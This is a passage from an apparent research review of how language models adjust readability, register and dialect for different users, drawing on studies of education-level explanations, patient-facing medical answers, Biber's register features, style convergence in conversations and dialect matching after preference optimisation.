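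Five open language models did better than any formula at rating the same summaries, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.56. Because there were so few summaries, the margins of error are wide, roughly −0.1 to 0.4 for Flesch–Kincaid and 0.36 to 0.71 for the best model. Cachola and colleagues also reported results from the best of three prompts, which slightly inflates the models' results. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) found that models estimate readability substantially better when they reason before answering. But Cachola and colleagues averaged several people's ratings of each summary, which removes the differences between readers that an assistant has to deal with.

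*Readability Research* (2021) makes a more basic distinction between predicting a text's level and finding out whether a change helped anyone read it. A readability formula does only the first. When a study finds that the grade level of a model's output fell, it shows that the model changed its wording, but researchers have to test readers to learn whether they understood more.

### The same explanation at three levels

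Joshi and colleagues showed explanations to readers. They had GPT-4 generate about 30,000 "why" questions from 50 examples, then removed duplicates and questions that were too specialised. This left 13,392, of which 6,217 were about science and technology and the rest about subjects such as law, culture and history. Four models each wrote three explanations per question, one each for adults whose education had ended at elementary school, high school and graduate school. The researchers told the models to leave out greetings and ornament so that the models would adjust the content and not just the tone.

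In the first study with people, participants acted as teachers. They read GPT-4's explanations for 400 of the questions and chose the level each one suited, without knowing the intended level. The majority choice of three participants matched the intended level about 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Most explanations seemed to be for high school readers. For 40 questions, the researchers also tested explanations that lay people had found on the web, and these matched 79 percent of the time.

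The lay people were the researchers themselves, who are not experts in most of the subjects. They looked for elementary explanations on the forum "Explain Like I'm Five", high school ones on blogs and general websites, and graduate ones in research papers. Participants can recognise journal prose as graduate-level whether or not it would help a graduate, so genre probably accounts for some of the 79 percent. Still, GPT-4 often didn't write like a journal when asked to address a graduate, though it could have.

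Joshi and colleagues also scored all the models' explanations on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which uses the same two counts as the grade formula but gives higher scores to easier texts.

| Model | Elementary school | High school | Graduate school |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 |

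They conclude that the three levels are indistinguishable by grade because most scores fall between high school and college. That conclusion is too strong for three of the four models. GPT-4's scores varied by about 14 points around each average. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random elementary explanation would be easier than a random graduate one about 82 percent of the time. The more serious failure is at the elementary level, where readers were supposed to have had about four years of schooling, but a score of 54 usually indicates text for the last years of high school.

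The topic seems to have interfered with the instructions. When a question resembled those on the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, participants were more likely to judge GPT-4's high school and graduate explanations as elementary. Neplenbroek and colleagues similarly found that a topic stereotyped by gender could outweigh what users had said about themselves.

In the second study, adults at each level of education judged whether explanations of 40 questions were informative to them. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced something the participant didn't know and connected it to something they did. Participants who found an explanation too simple got one from the level above, and those who couldn't connect it to anything they knew got one from the level below. By this measure, GPT-4's explanations suited learners about 20 percent less well than those from the web. The results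 were worst for physics graduates, who found GPT-4's graduate-level explanations informative for only 19 percent of questions.

That figure partly reflects the definition, since a physicist who already knows why the sky is blue can learn nothing new from a correct answer. But the same problem applied to the web explanations, and they did better. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because the researchers used only explanations that had matched their intended level in the first study. However, the participants could not ask follow-up questions, as a real user could.

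These studies used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, but the slider experiment by Panigrahi and August gives some idea of how newer models would do. When their five levels ran from child to expert, every model used more jargon for a teenager than for a child on at least about 98 percent of questions. GPT-5.1, however, used more jargon for an expert than for a graduate student on only 37 percent. The models' answers got longer at all four steps for at least 94 percent of questions, while the number of separate facts rose at all four steps for between 36 and 51 percent.

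A longer answer isn't necessarily harder to read. In one of Panigrahi and August's examples, from the version of the test for college students and researchers, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer for the more senior reader was longer because it explained "meta-reason" in plain words, while its answer for the junior reader used the term without explaining it. The newer models distinguish between children and older readers much more consistently than the GPT-4 results might suggest, but these counts only measure the direction of each change, not whether a child could follow the child's version. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a year old, and current models may do better.

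### Explaining a diagnosis

American health bodies, including the National Institutes of Health and the American Medical Association, advise writing for patients at or below a sixth-grade reading level. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 against this standard, using 156 prompts that asked the model to speak as a physician to a patient with a new diagnosis, such as pancreatic cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Each prompt gave the patient's age, gender, region and education.

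Claude and GPT-4o both wrote at a higher grade level for more educated patients. Claude's average rose from 6.8 for patients with a high school diploma or less to 12.1 for those with a medical degree, and GPT-4o's rose from 8.3 to 11.2. But across five readability formulas, the models' averages were between about grade 9 and grade 13. Gender and region made little difference to the grade level.

The lowest averages, 6.8 and 8.3, probably make the models look better than they were, because adults with little schooling probably got harder text than these figures suggest. The researchers didn't give children university degrees, so all the prompts about patients aged 8 and 12 were in the least educated group, where they made up a fifth of the prompts. The models also used their simplest language with minors, which lowered the group's averages.

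Yao and colleagues found that the replies to patients with medical degrees were also less emotionally warm. The evidence is weak, because the two models supplied the ratings and often disagreed with each other. If the finding is right, the models should not have made their replies less warm. A doctor who has just learned that she has pancreatic cancer can follow more technical language than most patients, but she doesn't need less sympathy.

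Newer models' answers can be harder to read when the prompt doesn't specify a writing style. *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with physicians on 50 questions from official health websites and 50 from an online consultation service. The models answered with a basic prompt and with one that asked for empathy. They were also told to rewrite the physicians' answers to improve the tone, clarity and accessibility while keeping the medical content. These are the average Flesch–Kincaid grades for GPT-5.

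| Text | Health websites | Online consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's answer | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5, basic prompt | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5, asked for empathy | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5, rewriting the physician's answer | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Given the basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote harder text than the physicians, at grade 14.3 on the website questions. Two older models, Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2, wrote at close to the physicians' grade level.

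Asking GPT-5 for empathy, a request about tone, also lowered the reading level of its answers to the website questions by almost seven grades. So difficulty and register are less separate in these models than they are in principle. A model that adopts the manner of a kind doctor seems to adopt the doctor's shorter words as well. But grade 10 is still well above the recommended level, which the physicians' answers didn't meet either.

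Patients' ratings did not match the formula's grades. On the website questions, they rated the physicians' answers 2.1 out of 5 for comprehensibility and GPT-5's basic answers 3.2, although GPT-5's were more than five grades harder. GPT-5 may have explained more, or organised its answers better. Its empathetic answers were seven grades easier than its basic ones but scored only 0.3 points higher, at 3.5.

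Simpler wording is only an improvement if the medical advice stays correct. Barone and colleagues checked this mainly by measuring how close each answer's overall meaning was to the physician's, and asking for empathy barely changed the results. They acknowledge that this measure can miss a wrong dose. Medical experts rated accuracy lower under the empathy prompt for three of the four models they compared, including a fall from 5.0 to 4.5 for Claude. The spread of those scores suggests that each average comes from only two ratings, so the lower scores are a reason to check for errors but don't prove that simplifying causes them.

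### How linguists measure register

In the 1980s, the linguist Douglas Biber developed a better method for describing register than a single scale from casual to formal. Such a scale would miss the differences between a news report and a legal contract, which are both formal but have little else in common.

1. Collect texts from many registers and count grammatical features in each one. Biber's 1988 study used 67 features and 23 registers.
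2. Use *factor analysis*, a statistical technique that finds groups of features that tend to rise and fall together across texts. Each group forms a *dimension*.
3. Interpret each dimension by asking what its features have in common.
4. Score any new text as Σ *w* *z*, where *z* is how far the text's count of a feature is from the average, in standard deviations, and *w* is the weight of that feature on the dimension.

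In *Multi-Dimensional analysis*, Biber traces the second step to a 1960 study by Carroll, who counted 39 variables in 150 passages, presumably by hand. The third step depends more on judgement. It rests on the premise that features occur together because they serve the same purpose in communication, which Biber sets out in *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from the 1988 book.

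The most important of Biber's six dimensions runs from "involved" to "informational". *Dimensions of English* lists some of the involved features, including contractions, questions, the present tense and verbs for private states such as "think". Nouns, long words and adjectives placed before nouns mark the informational end. Two versions of the same warning show the difference:

- "If you take ibuprofen, it can push your blood pressure up."
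- "Ibuprofen administration may result in elevation of blood pressure."

The first contains three pronouns and no unnecessary nouns. The second has no pronouns and turns the verbs "take" and "push up" into the nouns "administration" and "elevation". Linguists call such nouns *nominalisations*. They tend to be long, so changing the register also changes the readability score. Here the Flesch–Kincaid grade rises from 4.8 to 15.5, although the drug and the risk are the same. A model that often uses nominalisations will therefore tend to write difficult text even on simple subjects.

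### The register models fall into

Chat models do lean that way. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave six models the first 500 or so words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared each continuation with what the human had written next. The texts included academic papers, news, fiction, blogs, podcasts and film scripts, and all six models produced usable continuations for 8,290 of them.

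GPT-4o used nominalisations 2.1 times as often as the human writers. It used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", 5.3 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its continuations. The larger models were no closer to human style than the smaller ones.

Reinhart and colleagues attribute much of this to instruction tuning. They compared Llama 3 before and after that stage, and the untuned versions used most features at close to human rates. The untuned models had an advantage, since pretraining teaches models to continue a text. But the tuned versions were given the same 500 words and explicitly asked to match them, and they still drifted towards dense, noun-heavy prose. This may be because human readers often prefer such writing in short comparisons, or because the example replies used in training contain a lot of it. Developers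 don't publish enough about their training to show which explanation is right.

Users usually describe a situation rather than supply 500 words of the style they want, so the assistant has to work out what kind of language fits. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, tested this with seven open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families. Their prompts described the setting and topic of a real text, such as who was talking and about what, without quoting it. In each of five registers, they compared 600 texts by each model with 600 that people had written or spoken before the release of ChatGPT.

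They counted Biber's 67 features in every text and combined the counts into one distance, the *maximum mean discrepancy*. It starts from a similarity between two texts, *k* = exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between their feature counts and σ sets the scale. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = mean *k*(human, human) + mean *k*(model, model) − 2 × mean *k*(human, model)

If models and people write alike, a human text is on average as similar to a model's text as to another human's, and the result is close to zero. Unlike a comparison of averages, the result also rises if a model's texts match the human averages but are too similar to each other.

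Two random samples of human texts differed by at most about 0.0025. Every model differed from the human texts by more than that in every register.

| Register | Closest models | Some of the differences from human texts |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversation | Qwen 3 | Less involved, with more nouns |
| Introductions to research papers | Apertus 70B | Usually more narrative, with more split infinitives |
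| How-to articles (wikiHow) | Apertus 70B | Less openly persuasive, with more nouns |
| Short stories from an online forum | Qwen 3 | Usually less persuasive, with more nouns |
| BBC news | Qwen 3 | More sentences with a "that" clause as the subject |

The models used more nominalisations and present participial clauses than human writers did, as Reinhart and colleagues also found. The exception was Qwen's short stories. All the models also used longer words in all five registers.

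Ordinary nouns were too common in conversation, stories and how-to articles, but too rare in research papers. A writer who changes register in the right direction but not far enough would produce this pattern. But part of the shortage in research papers may arise because the software counts nominalisations separately, and a model that writes more of them may have less room for other nouns.

Showing the models up to three human examples of the register usually helped only a little, though Llama 3.1 8B improved a lot on stories and news. Rewording the prompts for conversation changed the distances but not the ranking of the models. In four of the five registers, the models' texts tended to vary less than people's.

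Conversation had one of the largest gaps, but that gap may matter least to users. The human texts were transcripts of people talking, presumably with interruptions and half-finished sentences, and someone who chats with an assistant about blood pressure tablets doesn't want a reply in that form. Nieth and colleagues note that a text can be close to human usage in these features and still be wrong or unconvincing. Their distance measure is more useful for registers whose readers expect certain conventions, such as news reports or how-to articles. The study also leaves out the strongest commercial models.

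*Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) used Biber's features to compare model-generated reports with expert writing and with student reports from before chatbots were common. The models' text was more densely informational than either, which suggests that chat models have not simply learned to write like experts. Text written this way is therefore too dense even for a pharmacologist, and much more so for the bus driver.

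The same tendency appears when models edit other people's work. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with a model had half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives compared with essays people wrote themselves. Even when asked to make only minimal edits to existing essays, models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. People revising essays usually changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5 percent. A tenant who asks a model only to tidy up "I've had no hot water for two weeks" could get back a sentence about a prolonged absence of hot water, with no "I" in it.

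## How far models copy their users' style

A model that drifts towards dense, noun-heavy prose can still copy its user in other ways, such as repeating the user's words or writing messages of a similar length. This convergence is different from agreeing with the user's opinions. Several studies have compared it with how people copy each other in conversation, counting pronouns, nouns and grammatical patterns but not features of dialect.

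### Measuring convergence

If a user writes "it doesn't work" and the reply contains "not", the model may not have copied anything, since plenty of replies contain "not" anyway. A measure that Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lillian Lee used in 2011 allows for this by subtracting the usual rate:

convergence = *P*(reply has the feature | message has it) − *P*(reply has the feature)

If 55 percent of all replies contain a negation, and 70 percent of replies to messages that contain one do, the score is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. A score of zero means the user's wording made no difference, and a negative score means divergence.

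The score also depends on how common the feature is in the messages. If half of the messages contain a negation, the figures above imply that 40 percent of replies to the other half contain one. If only a tenth of the messages contain a negation, and the model still uses one in 70 percent of its replies to those messages and 40 percent of its replies to the rest, the overall rate falls to 43 percent. The score then rises to 0.27, even though the model responds to each kind of message as before.

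### Taking over one side of a conversation

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models continue conversations between people. The models came from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, in eight sizes, each before and after instruction tuning. The conversations were everyday dialogues for English learners, film scripts and radio interviews. Each model read at least the first five turns and then wrote one speaker's remaining lines, so the researchers could compare each line with the original at the same point.

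The study measured how closely each line resembled the one before it. For lines of *a* and *b* words, the similarity in length is 1 − |*a* − *b*|/(*a* + *b*), so lines of 10 and 30 words score 0.5. Sixteen models and three sets of conversations gave 48 comparisons for each feature. In 30 of them, the models matched the other speaker's length significantly more closely than the original lines did. They reused more of the other speaker's words in 38 and more of the proper nouns in 17. Instruction-tuned models generally converged less than pretrained ones, but they repeated more proper nouns.

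Some of the apparent copying was accidental. One large pretrained Llama model seemed to match the other speaker's use of quantifiers, such as "some" and "many", too closely because it used few of them whatever the other speaker had said, and most of the lines it was answering had none. Some instruction-tuned models used conjunctions so often that they matched the other speaker's use of them less than people did.

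The length results are weak evidence about ordinary assistants, because the researchers capped the models' lines at 40 tokens and asked the models to continue a dialogue rather than help a user.

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalysed the everyday dialogues to measure how often each line reused grammatical patterns from the line before, such as a verb with two objects ("gave you the book"). All eight instruction-tuned models reused more patterns than people did, and more than their own pretrained versions. But their lines also had more grammatical structure, and overlapped more even with unrelated lines from other conversations. After Eberstadt adjusted for the amount of structure, the instruction-tuned models had about 40 percent lower odds of reusing a pattern than the pretrained ones. Five of the instruction-tuned models still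 reused patterns more than people did, and the other three did not differ reliably from people.

### Real conversations with ChatGPT

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) applied the convergence score to WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. The sample had up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. For comparison, Blevins scored two sets of English conversations between people, the everyday dialogues and technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The function-word score is an average across nine classes of word, including pronouns, articles and prepositions. The noun score is an average across the 100 most common nouns that passed a filter in each set.

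| Speaker (English) | Nouns | Function words | Negations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | .442 | .068 | .213 |
| ChatGPT's users | .141 | .035 | .081 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .132 | .036 | −.005 |
| People asking for Ubuntu support | .104 | .022 | .012 |
| People giving Ubuntu support | .103 | .020 | .011 |

In every language, ChatGPT converged on its users more than they converged on it, by a factor of about two to three on function words and three to four on nouns. The users converged on ChatGPT about as much as people converged on each other, except on negations, where they converged more. Blevins concludes that language models "dramatically overfit to their users' style", while people treat the models much like another person.

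### How much of the gap is copying?

A helpful answer has to repeat many of the user's nouns. If the bus driver asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets, a reply that mentions neither ibuprofen nor blood pressure is probably bad. The convergence score compares such replies with the model's replies in general, most of which are about something else, so it can't distinguish staying on the subject from copying.

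Blevins tried to limit this problem by counting only nouns with at least one synonym in WordNet, a lexical database, so that the speaker could have chosen a different word. But the resulting English list includes "code", "function" and "file", and a programmer's question about a function is hard to answer without using that word. The Ubuntu helpers were also answering technical questions, and their noun score was only .103, which suggests that the task doesn't explain the whole gap. However, the English ChatGPT conversations had more than ten times as much text per exchange as the Ubuntu ones, and a long reply has many more chances to repeat a word.

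Length also affects the comparison between the model and its users. Suppose that in 1,000 exchanges users write "file" in 50 messages, and the model, which writes more, uses it in 150 replies. Forty of the 50 messages get a reply containing "file", and 40 of the 150 replies are followed by a user message containing it. Repetition is equal in both directions, but the model's score is 80% − 15% = .65, while the users' score is 27% − 5% = .22. When repetition is equal, the ratio of the two scores is the ratio of how often each side uses the word, here 3 to 1.

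In this invented example the ratio is three, about the same as the real ratio for English nouns. The differences between word classes also fit this explanation. The model's advantage over users was smallest for prepositions, which even a short message usually contains, and largest for negations, which short messages often lack. Length may not explain the whole difference, but a threefold gap in scores does not show that the model is three times as responsive. The finding that users treat ChatGPT like another person needs the same caution, because it comes from comparing scores for messages of very different lengths.

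A cleaner test would use pairs of synonyms. For example, researchers could measure how often an assistant writes "tablets" instead of "pills" after a user writes each word. The subject would be the same in both cases, so a difference would reflect the user's choice of word.

### Whether users converge more as a chat goes on

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, used a different measure on 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, a newer model than those in Blevins's sample. They calculated how often each message used ten classes of function word, such as first-person pronouns and articles, then measured how much more each message resembled the partner's previous message than a random message from another conversation. Over turns 1 to 10, this gap averaged .068 for the model and .037 for users. The model still adapted more on this measure, which message length distorts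 less because it uses rates and treats both sides alike.

The task still affects how closely a model's text resembles the user's. The average user message had 324 tokens but the median had only 18, because some users pasted in long texts. A model that corrects someone's essay will produce text that resembles the essay, whether or not it adapts its style to the person.

The model adapted almost immediately. Its gap was .171 for the first reply, then stayed near .068. The users' gap started lower and grew by about .004 per turn (*p* = .003). Blevins, however, found no trend that held across all eight languages. On function words, for example, users and the model both converged more as the chat went on in Russian and less in Portuguese, and neither changed significantly in English.

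The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Blevins tests whether a feature in one message makes it more likely in the next, while Chen and colleagues test whether a user comes to resemble their own partner more than a stranger. If the model rarely says "I" and a user gradually says it less often, whatever the model has just written, the user will come to resemble the model more without responding more strongly to each reply. A user who responds equally strongly to every reply may also end up sounding more like the model.

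Users grew reliably more similar to GPT-4o only in their use of first-person singular and second-person pronouns. Their use of "I" and related words fell, but it also fell over the course of telephone conversations between people, which Chen and colleagues take as a general effect of warming up. GPT-4o used few such words, so the same decline would bring its users closer to it without any copying, and something like this seems to have happened.

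Chen and colleagues argue that automatic repetition would have affected articles and prepositions too, so the users may have been making a social adjustment. But these pronouns can also change when a user moves from describing a problem ("I have a form that I can't submit") to making requests ("can you make it shorter?"). The growth was also small. Without comparison to random partners, similarity rose in only 50.2 percent of conversations. There was no sign of growth in coding conversations, and in the full sample it was no longer significant when the analysis began at turn 2 instead of turn 1. These results are weak evidence that people gradually pick up a chatbot's style within a single conversation.

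### Newer models do not always copy more

In a naming game, GPT-5 reused its human partners' wording less than people did. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of players ten abstract figures made of simple shapes. In each of 50 rounds, one player described a figure for the other to pick out, and then they swapped roles. Pairs of people soon settled on short names such as "the ice skater".

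| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Shared wording, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | .43 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | .30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | about twice that of two people |

Shared wording is the number of words that two successive descriptions of the same figure had in common, divided by the number of distinct words across the two. When people proposed short names, GPT-5 often did not adopt them and kept describing triangles and angles. It could retain a description, because two copies of GPT-5 repeated each other's wording almost perfectly.

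The experimenters then told GPT-5 to use short, analogy-based descriptions and to shorten them as the game went on. Its games with people became somewhat more accurate, and messages became about as long as those of human pairs. But accuracy and shared wording were still lower than in human pairs. In Clark and Murphy's terms, a name that has already worked is part of the common ground. Using it is a different skill from copying the nouns in a question, and GPT-5 didn't do it reliably, even though repeating the name would have been easy.

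GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also showed little convergence when they played both sides of a conversation. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had models act out pairs such as a school principal and a teacher. They counted how many of eight word classes each speaker used at a rate closer to the partner's usual rate than to the usual rate for the speaker's own role. The count was about four for the GPT models, roughly what chance would produce, and six or seven for four smaller or older open models.

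Copying can also depend on which model is the partner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that models talking with Claude Haiku copied its bold type and its phrases for ending a conversation. None of these experiments repeats Blevins's measure on a current assistant, and GPT-5 is itself more than a year old.

### Why models copy

According to accommodation theory, much of human convergence comes from a wish for approval. Preference optimisation could give a model a similar tendency without any such wish, if human raters prefer replies that resemble their own writing. But in an experiment by Blevins and colleagues, instruction-tuned models usually converged less than pretrained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if rater approval were the main cause.

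People of lower status tend to adapt their speech more to those above them, but Vijjini and colleagues found no significant difference in how much high- and low-status characters adapted. Even a clear difference would not have shown that the models had a social motive, because they could have learned from human writing how subordinates talk.

A second explanation is *priming*, in which hearing a construction makes a person more likely to use it soon afterwards, without intending to. In people, the effect is strongest for rare constructions. Eberstadt likewise found that, in all 16 models, the preceding line raised reuse most for rare grammatical patterns. However, shared topics could also explain this result, since rare patterns may be tied to particular topics and consecutive lines usually share a topic. Priming also describes what happens without explaining how a network produces it.

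Next-word prediction could explain why pretrained models show stronger convergence, because pretraining rewards a model for continuing in the style of the text so far. This explanation doesn't require the model to be aware of a listener.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that models become more likely to produce a sentence after it appears in the prompt, even when it is false or irrelevant. For example, a model given "Paris is part of France" and then asked which country Tokyo is in becomes more likely to answer with the sentence about Paris. Liu and Chu tested 26 models, measuring how much a sentence's average log-probability per token changed when the sentence also appeared in the prompt. The effect was weaker in larger models.

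The researchers traced the effect to between 2 and 4 percent of the *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into later ones. Turning these heads off reduced the copying without harming performance. That is good evidence for a general copying mechanism, but the experiment tested exact sentences, and copying style may depend on other parts of the network.

Prediction is the best-supported explanation for why models copy at all, but it does not explain everything instruction-tuned models do. These models repeat more names than pretrained models, and Eberstadt found that their replies were closer in meaning to the previous line in all eight pairs. A simple reason is that developers train them to answer what the user has just asked.

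### How a chatbot's style affects its users

People may adjust their style before a chatbot has written anything. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of customer-service conversations in which people's first messages to language-model assistants were 14.5 percent less polite than those to human agents. This fits Bell's idea that speakers begin by adjusting to the listener they expect. It also qualifies Blevins's conclusion that people treat a model much like another person, because a user can respond to each reply as they would to a person's and still begin more bluntly.

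In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's own style made a difference. They asked 470 people to find an embassy on a city map within eight minutes. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave directions to 312 of them, in a friendly style for about half and a direct style for the rest. The other 158 read instructions one step at a time.

On a scale from 19 to 133, users rated their satisfaction with the conversation at 101.9 on average for the friendly guide and 95.9 for the direct guide. About 76 percent of the friendly guide's users found the embassy, compared with 62 percent of the direct guide's users, but people with only the written instructions did best.

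The difference in success may come from what the guides were told about clarification rather than from their tone. The prompt told the friendly guide to repeat the directions patiently if the user got confused, and to make sure the user understood. It told the direct guide to be curt and not to suggest any clarification. The map had more than one church and more than one castle, so a user who didn't ask which was meant could easily go to the wrong one. The experiment did not include a guide that was brief but still checked that the user had understood.

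The written instructions also had an unfair advantage. They included the fact that the correct church was the tallest one, while both chatbots were set up to reveal this only if the user asked. The result is therefore a good argument against making people ask for information they obviously need, but weaker evidence that chatting is a worse way to get directions.

The guide's style had little effect on how people wrote. Users of the friendly guide did not write longer messages than users of the direct one, and Derner and colleagues found no clear sign that either group copied its guide's general style or positive vocabulary. Some narrower features were correlated. For example, users tended to use more numbers in conversations where the guide did (a correlation of .39). But directions naturally involve numbers, and a correlation cannot show who was copying whom.

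In the naming game, by contrast, people wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for human partners, although nobody had told them which they were playing with. They may have been copying GPT-5's long descriptions, or adding detail because it kept choosing the wrong figure.

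## Whether to answer in the user's dialect

People who write to a chatbot in African American English usually get a reply in Standard American English, even though chatbots repeat many of their users' nouns and function words. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps to explain this. A user writes "My boss says the budget been canceled this month" and asks for advice. The reply can reuse "boss", "budget" and many of the pronouns, and still say that the budget "has been canceled". The studies of general style counted reused words like these as copying, but they did not count the missing "has", which marks the dialect.

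Kou and colleagues tested whether OLMo-2-7B, an open model, adapts to a user's dialect. They sent it the same requests in African American English and in Standard English and scored the replies with a function-word measure that Blevins and colleagues had used. After preference optimisation, the two sets of scores differed by only .002. A model can therefore echo a user's vocabulary without matching their dialect.

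Fleisig and colleagues reported in 2024 that chat models default to Standard English with speakers of African American English, Nigerian English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Kou and colleagues later asked which stage of training produces this default and whether training affects all varieties in the same way.

### Measuring dialect in a reply

The researchers wrote 287 requests, including small talk, requests for advice and how-to questions. They put each one into Standard American English and six other varieties: British, Australian, Appalachian and African American English, Singlish, and Nigerian Pidgin. They also made an informal and a formal version of each in Standard English. They then collected replies from 10 open model lineages, each a series of versions of one model that its developers released after successive stages of training.

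For each text, they calculated how often the writer used a dialect form where one was possible:

density = dialect forms / (dialect forms + standard forms that a dialect form could have replaced)

The *convergence ratio* compares the replies with the requests:

ratio = [density(replies to dialect) − density(replies to standard)] / [density(dialect requests) − density(standard requests)]

Suppose the dialect requests use dialect forms in 50 percent of the possible places and the standard versions never do. If replies to the dialect requests use them in 3 percent of places and replies to the standard versions in 1 percent, the ratio is 0.02/0.50 = 0.04. A ratio of 1 would mean that the replies differ as much as the requests do.

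The count leaves out quotations and any run of four words that also appears in the request, so a reply gets no credit for repeating "the budget been canceled". For spelling, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, the replies had too few places where a dialect form could appear, so the researchers counted dialect forms per 100 words instead. A low score for British spelling may therefore mean only that the reply contained fewer words like "colour" than the request did.

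### What training does to the replies

These are the ratios for OLMo-2-7B.

| Feature of the request | Pretrained | After instruction tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | .171 | .120 | .058 | .060 |
| Informal Standard English | .023 | .039 | .009 | .007 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | .012 | .006 | .003 | .003 |
| Singlish | .004 | .004 | .002 | .002 |
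| African American English | .001 | .001 | .001 | .000 |

Preference optimisation lowered the ratio for informal English in all 10 lineages and for British spelling in nine. Formal requests were the exception. OLMo-2-7B still scored .141 for formality afterwards, so it kept matching formal users but stopped matching informal ones.

The figures in the pretrained column are the least reliable because they depend on how researchers prompt a model that has not yet learned to chat. The figures above used a prompt laid out as a transcript. With the chat format used for the later versions, the pretrained model scored .413 for informal English instead of .023. On 225 real tweets in African American English, it scored .003 with the transcript and .150 with the chat format, compared with .009 after preference optimisation. So pretrained models can adopt a user's dialect, and training may remove more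 of this tendency than the table suggests. The drop between instruction tuning and preference optimisation is better evidence of training's effect, since the format stayed the same.

Commercial chatbots also answer African American English in Standard English. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues sent 100 of the requests to each of five chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none had a ratio above .009. Their ratios for British spelling were between .089 and .207. But for Nigerian Pidgin they ranged from .116 for GPT-5.3 to .502 for Kimi-K2.5, so a trained model can still reply in a low-prestige variety. The ratios for Nigerian Pidgin may be higher because it has enough grammar and vocabulary of its own for many linguists to call it a separate language, and chatbots normally reply in the user's language.

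The models can write the dialects they avoid. By default, OLMo-2-7B used features of African American English at 1 percent of the rate in real tweets. This rose to 57 percent when the researchers told it that the user wrote in the dialect and asked for a reply in it. An instruction to match the user's style, without naming a dialect, raised the ratio for British spelling from .058 to .104, but for African American English only from .001 to .003. Users who want a reply in their dialect will probably have to name it.

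### What preference optimisation favours

Two models that answer everyone in Standard English may still have learned different things about dialect. To look for such differences, Kou and colleagues took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English, and measured how much each stage of training changed their probabilities. For a reply *y* to a request *x*, the change per token is

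*r*(*y* | *x*) = [log *p*_after(*y* | *x*) − log *p*_before(*y* | *x*)] / length of *y*

The *matching bonus* is then

[*r*(matched | dialect request) − *r*(standard | dialect request)] − [*r*(matched | standard request) − *r*(standard | standard request)]

The first bracket measures how far training moved the model towards the matched reply when the user wrote in dialect. The second measures the same movement when the user wrote in Standard English, and is subtracted from the first. A negative bonus means that training moved the model away from matching dialect speakers in particular.

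Preference optimisation gave African American English a negative bonus in nine of the 10 lineages, while the bonus for British and Australian spelling was clearly negative in only one. Replies in British spelling are more probable to begin with than replies in Singlish, so the researchers adjusted for each matched reply's earlier probability and its length. After this adjustment, preference optimisation favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all 10 lineages, by an average of 0.020 per token. Over 100 tokens, that difference multiplies the relative odds by about seven. The models still almost never write dialect replies, because those replies start out so improbable.

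This is weaker evidence than "all 10 lineages" suggests. Kou and colleagues added the test after registering their plan. Their planned analysis found the same pattern in nine lineages, but the result was statistically clear in only two. Without the adjustment, the largest OLMo-2 model showed the opposite pattern.

The comparison also sets spelling against grammar and slang. "Colour" is correct in a British newspaper, while "the budget been canceled" is not standard written English in any country. The models may have learned to prefer any country's written standard without learning anything about the social prestige of its users. Singlish particles, such as "lah", are individual words, as British spellings are, yet the two moved in opposite directions in seven lineages, which counts against a simple difference between spelling and grammar. But the researchers acknowledge that their results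 cannot show that prestige is the cause.

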